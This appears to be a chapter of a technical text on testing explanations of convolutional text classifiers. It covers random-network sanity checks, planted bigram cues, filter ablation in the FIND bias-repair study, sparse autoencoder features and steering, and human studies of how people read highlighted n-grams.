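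Passing the check is much weaker evidence, because an incorrect explanation can also depend on the weights. Comparing the explanations of trained and untrained networks also requires a sense of how much two trained networks differ. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of transformer classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of their top layers. They then compared one network of each pair with a copy whose top layers were untrained. The table gives the average overlap between the top 25% of words, as a share of all the words on either list:

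| Explanation method | Two trained networks | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| slope | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Only SHAP clearly distinguished the untrained networks. All the networks shared a pretrained encoder, which probably accounts for some of the overlap.

Zafar and colleagues also found that explanations of untrained networks beat random rankings on a deletion test, which they count as a failure. That seems too strict, because an untrained network still computes something from its input, and a faithful explanation should identify the words that affect its output. But the result does mean that beating random rankings on this test is not evidence that an explanation reflects anything learned from the labels.

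Agreement with human highlights can be just as uninformative. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared trained and untrained networks, including a convolutional classifier with max-pooling. When the researchers averaged the gradients over the entries of each word's vector, explanations of the trained networks agreed with human highlights about as well as explanations of the untrained ones, or worse.

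### Tidy descriptions of random networks

The same check applies to lists of top-scoring text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of trained Pythia language models and of copies with random weights. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Another language model described each feature from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to judge which marked words in new examples activated the feature.

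In many settings, descriptions of random models scored about as well as descriptions of trained ones. Scores were near chance in a control where each word got a new random vector every time it occurred. Giving each word a fixed vector therefore seems to be enough to produce features that are easy to describe, even in an untrained model.

Features in the random models tended to respond to a single word, such as "papers", at every depth, while later layers of the trained models had features that responded to a wider variety of words. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is insufficient evidence of learned computation, not that the features of trained models are meaningless.

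Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but held part of the autoencoder at or near its random starting values. Descriptions of the resulting features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They also ran a test with a known answer, using artificial activations built from 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although those three designs accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations.

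A convolutional filter with random weights, like a trained one, gives each word a fixed score in each slot, so a few high-scoring words will tend to dominate its list of top-scoring n-grams. Counting how many different words supply most of the score would therefore be a more informative way to compare a trained filter's list with those of random filters than judging whether each list is coherent.

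### What a planted cue leaves open

The right answer is known only for the planted cue, so the test would not detect an explanation that ranks the cue first and orders the other tokens arbitrarily. The network also differs from the one people want explained, because it learned from altered data. Zhou and colleagues recommend training a network that must use a known feature and trying the explanation method on it before relying on that method elsewhere.

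The answer assumed to be known can itself be wrong. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) trained image classifiers intended to have known differences in what they rely on, and found that some explanation methods tend to credit unimportant features. Zhou and colleagues object that one of these classifiers, trained to recognise backgrounds, could ignore the foreground object even though it matched the label. Flipping labels at random rules out this kind of mistake.

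Artificial cues may also be easier to find than natural ones. In image experiments by Zhou and colleagues, SHAP assigned a larger share of the attribution to a watermark when it was larger, though the networks were also highly accurate with small watermarks. A made-up token is conspicuous in a similar way, while a natural phrase such as "quite good" is one of many that provide similar evidence. A method that finds planted tokens could therefore still miss the phrases that matter in ordinary reviews.

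Missing cues are also harder to explain. When only one class of pictures had a watermark, explanations often identified the watermark where it was present but did worse where its absence determined the class. N-gram highlights have the same limitation, because they can only mark text that is there.

### A planted bigram in a convolutional classifier

A planted bigram (a two-word n-gram) could test rankings of n-grams by filter score, contribution and deletion effect. The two words have to be adjacent because a one-layer network with max-pooling can't detect the order of words that never share a window. Bastings and colleagues allowed up to 50 tokens between their two words.

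The filters should also have an added constant, as in Kim's design. Suppose the made-up words "dax" and "blick" each add 3 to a filter's score when in the right slot, ordinary words add nothing, and the constant is −4. "Dax blick" then scores 2, while either word alone scores −1, which rectification sets to zero. Without the constant, a lone "dax" would score 3, half as much as the pair, so it would tend to count as weak evidence.

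The test could proceed as follows:

1. Copy some reviews and insert "dax blick" or "blick dax", chosen at random. Label the copy positive for "dax blick" and negative for "blick dax", whatever the review says. Insert single made-up words into other reviews without changing their labels.
2. Train a network with two-word filters on the original and altered reviews together, and a second network on the original reviews alone.
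3. Test both on new reviews in which the planted pair contradicts the original sentiment. The first network should be right nearly every time. If it recognised only "dax blick", it would classify a glowing review with "blick dax" as positive.
4. Rank the n-grams in each planted review by highest filter score, by total contribution to z in favour of the predicted class, and by the fall in support for that class after deletion.
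5. Record how often each ranking puts the planted pair first, and its average position.

Deleting "great dax" also destroys "dax blick", so the deletion ranking may put "great dax" first. Counting any n-gram that contains a planted word as a hit in all three rankings would avoid penalising deletion for this.

A cue that appears only once is an easy test of the deletion effect because it has no runner-up. Some test reviews should therefore contain the pair twice, as the invented example below shows. In the example, each phrase belongs to a different filter, the bias is zero, and no other n-gram scores above zero.

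| N-gram | Filter score | Contribution to z | Fall in z if deleted, one pair | Fall in z if deleted, two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the plot | 6.0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| truly awful | 5.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| dax blick | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

The planted pair ranks last by filter score, although it determines the prediction. It ranks first by contribution in both versions. By deletion effect, it ranks first when it appears once, but when it appears twice, deleting only one copy changes nothing and "the plot" ranks first. Deleting both copies together would lower z by 6.0.

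On real data, filter score might do better than this for an artificial reason. The vectors of made-up words affect no other phrases, so training can lengthen them until the pair outscores everything else. Fixing them at the length of a typical word vector would prevent this. A tester could also make the pair less reliable, for example by having it match the label only 80% of the time, so that the network has to combine it with the rest of the review. The correct ranking for any single review would then be unknown, but a ranking that reflects the network should place the pair lower on average as the network relies on it less.

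## Switching off filters instead of deleting words

Filter ablation changes a filter's pooled value directly, rather than indirectly by deleting a phrase from the text. The tester runs the network on the intact text, sets one filter's pooled value to zero and computes the output with the last layer from the other values. The filter's next-highest-scoring n-gram therefore can't replace the selected one.

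With one linear layer after pooling, the result is easy to predict. If z₋ⱼ is the value of z with filter j switched off, then

z − z₋ⱼ = v_j p_j

The fall in z is the filter's contribution, so for a single text, switching off one filter reveals nothing that the output weights don't already show. In the invented review from earlier sections, filter A selected "works perfectly" and had "is excellent" as its runner-up:

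| Change | z | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| delete "works perfectly" | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| delete "works perfectly" and "is excellent" | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| switch off filter A | −0.9 | 0.29 |

Ablation removes slightly more than deleting both phrases does, because after the deletions the filter still passes on a score of 0.4 from some other n-gram. Ablation measures how much the output depends on the filter's value, but someone who sees "works perfectly" highlighted probably wants to know how much the output depends on the customer having written those words. The phrase also still affects the output through any other filters that selected it.

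Ablation is more useful when a hidden layer follows the pooling, because v_j is then no longer fixed and gradient-based estimates can fail. Ablating groups of filters across a whole test set also shows how many predictions change or how much accuracy falls.

The drawback of switching off filters is that the last layer may receive a combination of values it never received in training. As in keep-only tests, zeroing a filter whose output is normally nonzero removes a contribution that the bias was trained to balance.

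A filter's value can be replaced with its average instead of zero. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that setting units in image classifiers to their average did more damage than setting them to zero. This may be because rectification often makes those units zero anyway. A text filter's maximum over a whole review is zero much less often, so the result may not carry over.

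Dropout sets random units to zero during training, which makes zeroed units less unusual inputs for the rest of the network when filters are switched off later. Morcos and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout, and the networks lost little accuracy until the share of units switched off exceeded the share dropped in training.

### Filters that people rated

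The most thorough ablation study of convolutional text classifiers is in *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020). The FIND method repairs a classifier by switching off bad filters, which people identify by looking at the n-grams each filter selects.

Each network had 30 filters, ten each for windows of two, three and four words, and a single layer between pooling and output. For each filter, the researchers made a word cloud of the n-grams it had selected from the training texts, with higher-scoring n-grams in larger type. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his". Ten workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged each cloud.

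To switch filters off, the researchers added a table of ones and zeros, Q, to the last layer:

o = softmax((W ⊙ Q)p + b)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and b holds one constant per class. Q starts as all ones, and setting a filter's column to zero disconnects that filter from every class. The researchers then froze the filters and retrained W and b on the original training data.

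Their first experiment tested whether the clouds showed how useful a filter was. They trained one set of networks on only 500 Yelp reviews and another on 100 Amazon reviews from four product categories, so that some filters would be good and others would have learned accidental patterns in a small sample. For Yelp, the workers chose from five answers, ranging from "mostly conveys positive sentiment" to "mostly conveys negative sentiment". These answers scored −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 if the output weights favored the negative class, and the reverse if they favored the positive class.

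The researchers averaged the ten scores and sorted the filters into three ranks of ten, with the best in rank A and the worst in rank C. Some workers read one rank C filter's cloud as positive, but the filter's output weight was higher for the negative class (0.385) than for the positive class (0.209).

The table gives macro F1 on the test reviews, averaged over three networks. For each class, F1 combines the share of its texts that the network classifies correctly with the share of the network's predictions of that class that are correct. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over the classes.

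| Filters switched off | Yelp | Amazon Products |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| rank A | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| rank B | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| rank C | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| ranks A and B | 0.599 | 0.556 |
| ranks A and C | 0.678 | 0.669 |
| ranks B and C | 0.705 | 0.754 |

Switching off the best-rated filters lowered the score more than switching off any other single rank on both datasets. Every rank contains ten filters, so the number of filters can't explain the difference. Switching off the worst-rated filters, rank C, raised the Yelp score by 0.011, which is small next to the standard deviation of about 0.04 between runs. On Amazon Products it lowered the score by 0.008, so even these filters were of some use.

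The rank C filters contributed more when the rank A filters were off. On Amazon Products, switching off rank A lowered performance by 0.085 and switching off rank C lowered it by 0.008, but switching off both lowered it by 0.160. The rank C filters probably duplicated information from rank A, in which case switching them off alone would understate what they could contribute.

### Repairing biased classifiers

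The second experiment used networks that had learned gender bias from their training data. One set classified short biographies as those of surgeons or nurses. Such classifiers tend to misclassify female surgeons and male nurses. Another set was trained to detect abusive language, using data in which texts about women were often labelled abusive.

The researchers measured bias by comparing error rates. The false-positive gap is

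|FPR − FPR_male| + |FPR − FPR_female|

where FPR is the false-positive rate on all texts and the other two are the rates on texts that mention men or women. The false-negative gap has the same form. For the biographies, a false positive is a surgeon whom the network classified as a nurse.

This time the workers chose between the two classes and "it could be either". The researchers told them not to treat gendered words as a sign of either class. They switched a filter off if the majority did not choose the class that the filter's output weights favored.

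| Task and who chose the filters | Filters off | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surgeon or nurse, none off | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| surgeon or nurse, crowd | 11.33 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| surgeon or nurse, one annotator | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| abusive language, none off | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| abusive language, crowd | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
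| abusive language, one annotator | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

For the biographies, the crowd workers' choices reduced both gaps substantially with little loss in performance. But they had kept filters that selected phrases such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students", because these phrases indicate an occupation. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues therefore asked one annotator to switch off every filter whose prominent n-grams contained gendered words, and the gaps shrank further.

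For abusive language, the crowd's choices made the bias worse. Many of the remaining filters selected phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". With 12 other filters switched off, the retrained last layer may have given those filters more weight, but nobody checked. The single annotator's stricter rule reduced both gaps but lowered macro F1 by four points. The clouds were accurate enough to show the problem in this case, but the crowd's rule kept any filter whose phrases fitted its class, even if those phrases also carried the bias.

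### Names that worked in one dataset

The third experiment tested networks on texts from a different source than their training data. One set learned to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in the 20 Newsgroups dataset. The crowd's answers led to switching off an average of 14.33 of the 30 filters. Macro F1 then fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on other newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same two subjects.

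Many of the prominent words in the clouds for atheism were names of people who posted in the newsgroup, including Keith, Gregg and Schneider. These names helped to classify other posts from the newsgroup, but not web pages. Switching filters off helped much less for networks trained on clothing reviews, where the crowd rejected only six filters. Macro F1 fell from 0.862 to 0.856 on clothing and rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music. One rejected filter responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in positive reviews.

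Workers rejected those filters because a surname is not a good reason to classify a text as atheist, but the drop in performance on newsgroup posts suggests that the filters had helped the network classify those posts. Highlighting "Keith" to explain a prediction could therefore have been faithful, like highlighting the surname "Kolstad" in the electronics posts.

### How much of this is due to the n-grams?

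The first experiment is good evidence that people can learn something about a filter from the n-grams it selects, but the ranking also depended on the filter's output weights. A filter scored well only if the crowd's reading of its cloud agreed with those weights. For Amazon Products, the researchers rescaled each filter's four output weights to run from 0 to 1, then scored the filter by the rescaled weight of the category the worker chose. Two filters with the same cloud could therefore be ranked A and C if their weights differed.

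Neither scoring rule considers how large a filter's weights are relative to those of other filters. Filters with clear clouds may tend to have large weights, because training strengthens a filter that reliably indicates a class. Ranking the filters by the size of v_j would have shown whether the crowd's judgments added anything, but the study did not do this.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the word clouds mattered. The researchers repeated the experiment with LSTMs, using clouds of the words that seemed to affect each feature most, and combined the crowd's answers with the output weights similarly. On Yelp, switching off rank A lowered macro F1 only from 0.799 to 0.798, while switching off rank B lowered it to 0.785. So combining people's answers with output weights doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. But the LSTM features were highly redundant. Switching off any 20 of the 30 lowered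 macro F1 by less than 0.05, which limited how much the ranks could differ.

Retraining the last layer also changes what the experiment measures, as in remove-and-retrain tests. The new last layer can give more weight to filters that duplicate the ones switched off, so the drop in performance shows only how much useful information the remaining filters lack. But retraining also lets the bias adjust to the missing values, which removes much of the problem with zeros. Reporting results before and after retraining would help separate the two effects.

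Macro F1 also doesn't measure how much a filter affects the output. A filter that often pushes reviews toward the wrong class may determine many predictions, and switching it off would then raise macro F1. The rank C filters on Yelp could have been of this kind, so their slight negative effect on the score doesn't mean that they had little influence.

Finally, the results are averages over as many as 38,000 test reviews. They support using clouds of selected n-grams to judge what a filter is good for overall, but they don't show that the n-gram a filter selected from a particular review affected that review's classification. A filter may select several kinds of phrase, and in many reviews it selects a weak match that is nothing like the n-grams printed largest in its cloud.

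### Selective filters and important filters

A cloud full of praise suggests that a filter is selective, meaning that it has much higher values for one class than for the others. It is tempting to assume that selective filters are the important ones. Morcos and colleagues tested this assumption in image classifiers by calculating each unit's class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

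Here μ_max is the unit's average value for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that is active for only one class has a selectivity of 1, and a unit with the same average for every class has a selectivity of 0.

They then switched off each unit and measured how much the network's loss changed. If selective units were more important, switching them off should change the loss more. In networks trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and loss change was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

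The formula suggests why selectivity could also fail in a text classifier. Selectivity leaves out the output weight, and it penalises any filter that produces a substantial value for every text, as max-pooled filters usually do. Suppose a filter averages 4 on positive reviews and 3 on negative ones, and its output weight v_j is 2. Its selectivity is only 1/7, but it moves z by 2 × (4 − 3) = 2 between an average positive review and an average negative one. Another filter averages 0.5 and 0, with an output weight of 0.2. Its selectivity is 1, but it moves z by only 0.1.

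Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that the effect of losing a unit doesn't show up in overall accuracy. In a network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of place, they switched off a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy for youth hostels fell by 23% and for bedrooms by 15%. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, when switched off individually, lowered accuracy by over 10% for at least one class.

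When the researchers erased random mixtures of units, the worst-hit class suffered less damage than when they erased single units. This comparison was needed because, with 365 classes, the largest drop would look impressive even if the changes were partly noise. Selectivity predicted this worst-case damage fairly well but remained a poor guide to overall accuracy. The two research groups therefore agree on the measurements but disagree about which of them matters.

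The more detailed measurement is more relevant to explaining a prediction. A filter for "battery life" may have no visible effect on average accuracy and still determine the label of the few reviews that mention batteries. With only two classes, per-class accuracy would not reveal this, so a tester would have to look separately at the reviews where the filter's pooled value is high.

Redundancy complicates both studies, since another unit may supply the same information when one is missing. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) add in *Selectivity considered harmful* that ablation can only show whether selective units matter in an already trained network, not whether the network needed to learn them. They therefore trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), those experiments showed that networks do not need selective units and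 sometimes do better without them.

### What activates a feature and what it does

Researchers who study language models face the same problem with the features of sparse autoencoders, which they usually describe from the texts that activate them most. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare such descriptions with how changing the feature affects the output.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features of two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. Both scores start from the words that a feature's weights appear to promote. The input score is high if these words activate the feature, and the output score is high if amplifying the feature makes the model more likely to produce them. Few features scored high on both.

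One feature responded strongly to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", rather than write about anything primary. Amplifying another feature, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, made the model write about hair. In general, early-layer features had high input scores and late-layer features had high output scores.

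The distinction is useful for steering, which means amplifying a feature to influence what a model writes. When Arad and colleagues dropped features with output scores below 0.1, the average steering score on one benchmark rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. The filtered scores are about 1.9 and 1.2 times the unfiltered ones. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to lower scores from an earlier study.

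In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared feature descriptions based on the texts that activated a feature with descriptions based on the words the feature promoted. They tested how well each description matched the feature's effect on output by having a language model use it to pick, from three candidates, the text written with that feature amplified. Descriptions based on activating text usually did worse on this test and better on a test of what activates the feature, with differences of up to 15–30%.

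The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features. In 41% of cases they were similar. In 23% the output description was a broader version of the other, and in another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. One such feature responded to text about business competition and promoted words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". In the remaining 13%, they had no clear relation. All the descriptions compared had passed both tests, so mismatches may well be more common among ordinary features.

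*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) reports a similar split for features built to represent concepts chosen beforehand, such as gender or language. Across 15 tasks and ten language models, features built from activations were best at detecting a concept, while features built from gradients were best at changing the output. In the same activation space, averaging gradients instead of activations roughly doubled the effect on the output.

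How often a feature is active is also a poor guide to whether it affects the output. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compared the two using 20 autoencoders of four types. The overall rank correlation was 0.24, but within three of the four types it was negative, between −0.70 and −0.10.

### The closest parallel to a phrase-detecting filter

Some sparse autoencoder features respond to a single word and its variants, much as a filter may respond to one phrase. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) switched off thousands of these features and measured the change in the model's score for that word. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested, this lowered the score significantly more than switching off other features of similar strength. So on average, these features affect the model's score for the word they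 detect.

The effect varied a lot around this average. Switching off a feature for a number or digit changed the score by more than 0.1 in 58% of cases, compared with 13% for ordinary nouns. Most of the noun detectors therefore had little measurable effect on the score.

The result also depended on which autoencoder had produced the feature. In the LlamaScope family, the word kept a similar rank among the model's candidate words, as read from the same layer, 96–98% of the time after the feature was removed. Cho and colleagues attribute this to other features carrying the same information. In another family, the figure was mostly 62–71%. A feature can therefore have a statistically clear effect on a word's score without being needed to maintain the word's rank, just as a filter can add to z without determining the label.

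A one-layer convolutional classifier has the same division between activation and effect, in a much simpler form. The weights f_j determine which n-grams activate a filter, and v_j determines what the filter does to z, so we can tell from the weights, without an experiment, whether a filter is like the "primary" feature or the "hair" feature. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* that a feature's connections to later parts of a language model help to predict its effect. In the classifier, a filter's only such connection is v_j.

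The percentages from language models do not apply to convolutional text classifiers. They depend on the layer and the autoencoder, and a language-model feature can promote any of thousands of words, whereas a filter can only push toward one class or another. Later layers of a language model can also adjust when a feature is removed. A one-layer classifier has nothing after pooling that can adjust, so any redundancy must come from other filters that selected the same or similar phrases.

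The figures from Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues better show how often activating text misleads people about a text filter. The crowd's reading did not match the class that the output weights favored for 38–48% of filters in the bias and newsgroup experiments and 20% in the clothing experiment. These figures include clouds that workers thought could fit either class, so not every mismatch is a filter that did the opposite of what its phrases suggested. Printing the sign and size of v_j beside each cloud would remove this source of error with no downside.

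A stricter test of *FIND*'s word clouds would need a control like the one in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026). That study switched off sets of features that seemed to help language models learn from examples in a prompt, then compared the effect with that of switching off 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly their features were active. Accuracy fell by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, depending on the task and the autoencoder.

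A tester could switch off the ten filters in a text classifier that have the clearest clouds, chosen without looking at the output weights, and then do the same with random sets of ten that have similar pooled values and similar sizes of v_j. The tester should leave the last layer unchanged and measure the share of individual predictions that change. If switching off the clear filters changed no more predictions than switching off the matched sets, their n-grams would be easier to read but no more important to the output.

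## What readers conclude from highlighted phrases

Crowd workers who saw a word cloud of a filter's n-grams often misjudged which class the filter supported. Phrases highlighted in a single text can mislead people too. If the network did not rely on a highlighted phrase, the explanation is unfaithful, which deletion tests, planted cues and filter ablation can help detect. Readers can also misunderstand a phrase that the network did rely on, for example by mistaking part of a complaint for praise. Tests on the network alone can't reveal such misreadings, so researchers have to ask people how they interpret the highlights.

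### Nine explanation methods tested on people

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni did this for convolutional classifiers with a hidden layer. They recruited 367 people online to judge explanations for Amazon reviews, and 121 people with a background in science or engineering for abstracts of papers in computer science, mathematics and physics. Each explanation consisted of up to three top-ranked words or n-grams, and the participants had three tasks:

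- **Choose the better network.** Participants saw a text that a good network and a worse one had put in the same class, with each network's evidence highlighted, and chose the more reasonable network.
- **Guess the prediction.** They saw only the evidence for a prediction that the network had made with over 90% confidence, and guessed the predicted class.
- **Guess the true class.** They saw the evidence for and against a prediction with under 70% confidence, along with the class probabilities but not the text, and guessed the correct class.

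A confident right answer scored 1 and an unsure right answer scored 0.5. Wrong answers scored -1 if confident and -0.5 if unsure. Each task used 100 texts per dataset, and the networks had misclassified half of them. The table gives the average scores, with Amazon reviews first and abstracts second.

| Explanation method | Choose the better network | Guess the prediction | Guess the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
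| random words | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| random n-grams | 0.02 / −0.12 | 0.12 / 0.29 | −0.01 / 0.02 |
| LIME | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 / −0.03 | 0.13 / 0.26 | −0.02 / −0.06 |
| LRP, n-grams | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.21 / 0.26 | −0.03 / −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, n-grams | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.23 / 0.38 | 0.05 / 0.02 |
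| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 / −0.03 | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.05 / 0.06 |
| decision trees | −0.05 / −0.13 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.10 / −0.11 |

On Amazon reviews, no method was significantly better than random highlights at revealing the worse network, and the participants barely agreed with one another. Even faithful highlights could have produced this result, because the two networks may have relied on much the same phrases, which would make their highlights look alike. The worse network had trained for one pass through the data instead of eight, but its macro F1 was 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the better one.

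LIME was the best method for guessing the prediction, followed by Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees. Their highlights led participants to the network's answer even when it was wrong. For Amazon reviews, Grad-CAM-Text scored 0.64 on correct predictions and 0.66 on incorrect ones. To score on an incorrect prediction, a participant had to name the same wrong class as the network. Someone who saw only these highlights would have had little reason to suspect an error.

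How a method displays its results also affected the scores. The two versions of LRP use the same relevance scores for words, but the n-gram version adds them up and displays whole phrases. It did better than the word version on both datasets. For abstracts, even random n-grams scored slightly higher than the words LRP ranked highest, probably because a few consecutive words of an abstract often reveal its subject.

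People guessing the true class could see the network's probabilities and tended to agree with its prediction. When the explanation was random words, they scored 0.53 on Amazon reviews that the network had classified correctly and −0.43 on those it had misclassified. Most real explanations gave similar results, so the explanations seem to have added little to what people learned from the probabilities.

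In one exception, an explanation was useful without being convincing. The network classified a computer science abstract as physics, and LRP highlighted "armed bandit settings with", "the Wasserstein distance" and "derive policy gradients" as evidence for physics. A participant recognised the terms and confidently chose computer science, although the network gave that class a probability of 7%.

None of these scores measures faithfulness. Phrases score well on the prediction-guessing task when people associate them with the predicted class. Words picked from a dictionary would therefore score well and a surname like "Kolstad" would score badly, regardless of which the network had used.

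### Copying the network with a decision tree

The decision-tree method replaces the layers after max-pooling with a series of yes-or-no questions. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the training texts and record the pooled values and the predicted class for each text.
2. For each class, fit a tree that predicts from the pooled values whether the network will choose that class. Each question in the tree asks whether one filter's pooled value is above a threshold.
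3. Assign each filter to the class whose score correlates most strongly with the filter's pooled value.
4. To explain a prediction, follow the predicted class's tree from the top. Whenever a pooled value is above the threshold, show the n-gram that supplied it, as evidence for the prediction if the filter belongs to the predicted class and as evidence against it otherwise.

The two trees for the better Amazon network had 5,535 and 5,537 nodes (questions and end points) and agreed with the network on about 85% of test reviews. The trees for abstracts had only 325 to 565 nodes but agreed with their network more often, about 89% of the time. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that sentiment is the more complex task, since many reviews mention both good and bad points, while individual keywords can often identify an abstract's subject.

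If a few phrases usually determined the Amazon network's predictions, a much smaller tree should have been able to copy it. In a tree with 2,768 end points, the average end point is at least 11 questions from the top, but the explanations averaged only two n-grams. They also omitted every question answered "no", because a pooled value below the threshold adds no phrase to the display.

The size of a tree is only a rough guide, however. Suppose a network chooses the positive class whenever filter 1's pooled value is higher than filter 2's. Two phrases would explain each prediction completely, but a tree that tests one filter at a time would need many thresholds to approximate this rule. The Amazon trees also had 100,000 training texts, compared with 6,000 for the abstracts, and a tree with more examples can grow more branches. Refitting the Amazon trees on 6,000 reviews would show how much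 of the difference comes from the amount of data.

### A negation outside the window

The reviewer of a kitchen utensil complained that the handles didn't fit "comfortably in my hand", but Grad-CAM-Text ranked that phrase as the strongest evidence for the positive class. An invented four-word filter shows how this can happen. In this filter, "comfortably" adds 3 to the score in any slot, "hand" adds 1 in the last slot, "n't" subtracts 4 in any slot, and the other words add nothing. The table compares the n-grams that contain "comfortably" with the corresponding ones from a review in which the handles did fit.

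| Actual review | Score | Handles did fit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| did n't fit comfortably | −1 | handles did fit comfortably | 3 |
| n't fit comfortably in | −1 | did fit comfortably in | 3 |
| fit comfortably in my | 3 | fit comfortably in my | 3 |
| comfortably in my hand | 4 | comfortably in my hand | 4 |

The filter's max-pooled score is 4 in both cases because, although the filter penalises the negation, max-pooling selects an n-gram that doesn't contain it. A wider window would not necessarily help, because a ten-word filter also scores the n-gram that starts at "comfortably", which leaves out the negation. The penalty works only if the filter gives the positive word a high score late in the window, as with "useful" in the third slot of "is not useful", because the n-gram then has to include the words before it.

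Another filter may still respond to the negation and lower the positive score. Grad-CAM-Text listed "The handles did n't" as evidence against the positive class but ranked it fifth, so participants who saw the top three phrases would not have seen it. Even the longer list splits one complaint into a phrase that looks like praise and a fragment, and it leaves out the verb "fit".

Even if the network did count these four words in favour of the product, readers would be wrong to conclude that the customer found the handles comfortable. A person who can see the whole review will probably notice the problem, but participants guessing the true class saw only the phrases and could not. Showing the full sentence around each highlighted n-gram would prevent many such misunderstandings.

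The same review shows that methods can disagree about whether a phrase supports a class or counts against it. Grad-CAM-Text listed "not what I wanted" as evidence against the positive class, while the n-gram version of LRP listed it as evidence for that class. Both could be partly right, since a phrase can count both for and against a class, but a reader who saw only one list would not suspect that the phrase's role was in doubt.

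### How people read highlights

Filters run across sentence boundaries, so an n-gram can join the end of one sentence to the start of the next. In the utensil review, the second-strongest evidence for the positive class was "I wanted : These", which joins the title to the first sentence. Some participants said they marked down such highlights, including one that ran from "algorithm" into "In this paper". Such an n-gram may be exactly what the filter scored. Trimming it to fit the grammar would make the explanation more plausible but less faithful.

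People also preferred explanations with more highlights when the content seemed equally good. This preference hurt the decision trees' ratings, because the better network's tree tended to highlight fewer phrases. It could also favor a display that pads a short explanation with irrelevant n-grams.

Even an accurate display can mislead readers about how much each word matters. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) reports three studies in which people saw sentences with words coloured by importance and rated how important a single word was to the model. The researchers expected longer words to seem more important because their coloured area is larger. They also suspected that people's own sense of which words express an opinion would influence their ratings.

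*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) repeated the experiment with Wikipedia texts instead of restaurant reviews. A word's length, capitalisation and grammatical role, and the order in which people saw the sentences, again significantly affected the ratings. These effects appeared with both SHAP scores and random colours, so they can't come only from real differences in importance. The words next to a word also affected how important it seemed.

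Neither study tested n-gram highlights, but they seem especially prone to such effects. If a display gives all of "comfortably in my hand" the same colour, "comfortably" covers the largest area, whether or not it contributed most of the score. A four-word n-gram also usually covers more of the page than a two-word one with the same contribution. Printing each n-gram's contribution as a number beside it would let readers compare contributions without relying on the coloured area.

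### Text snippets for medical codes

Hospitals assign standard codes to each patient's diagnoses and procedures, mainly for billing and statistics. When a network suggests a code, the person checking it needs to find the relevant passage in a long record. Highlights can save time here even if they don't show what led to the suggestion, but they may also make the person trust how the network chose the code.

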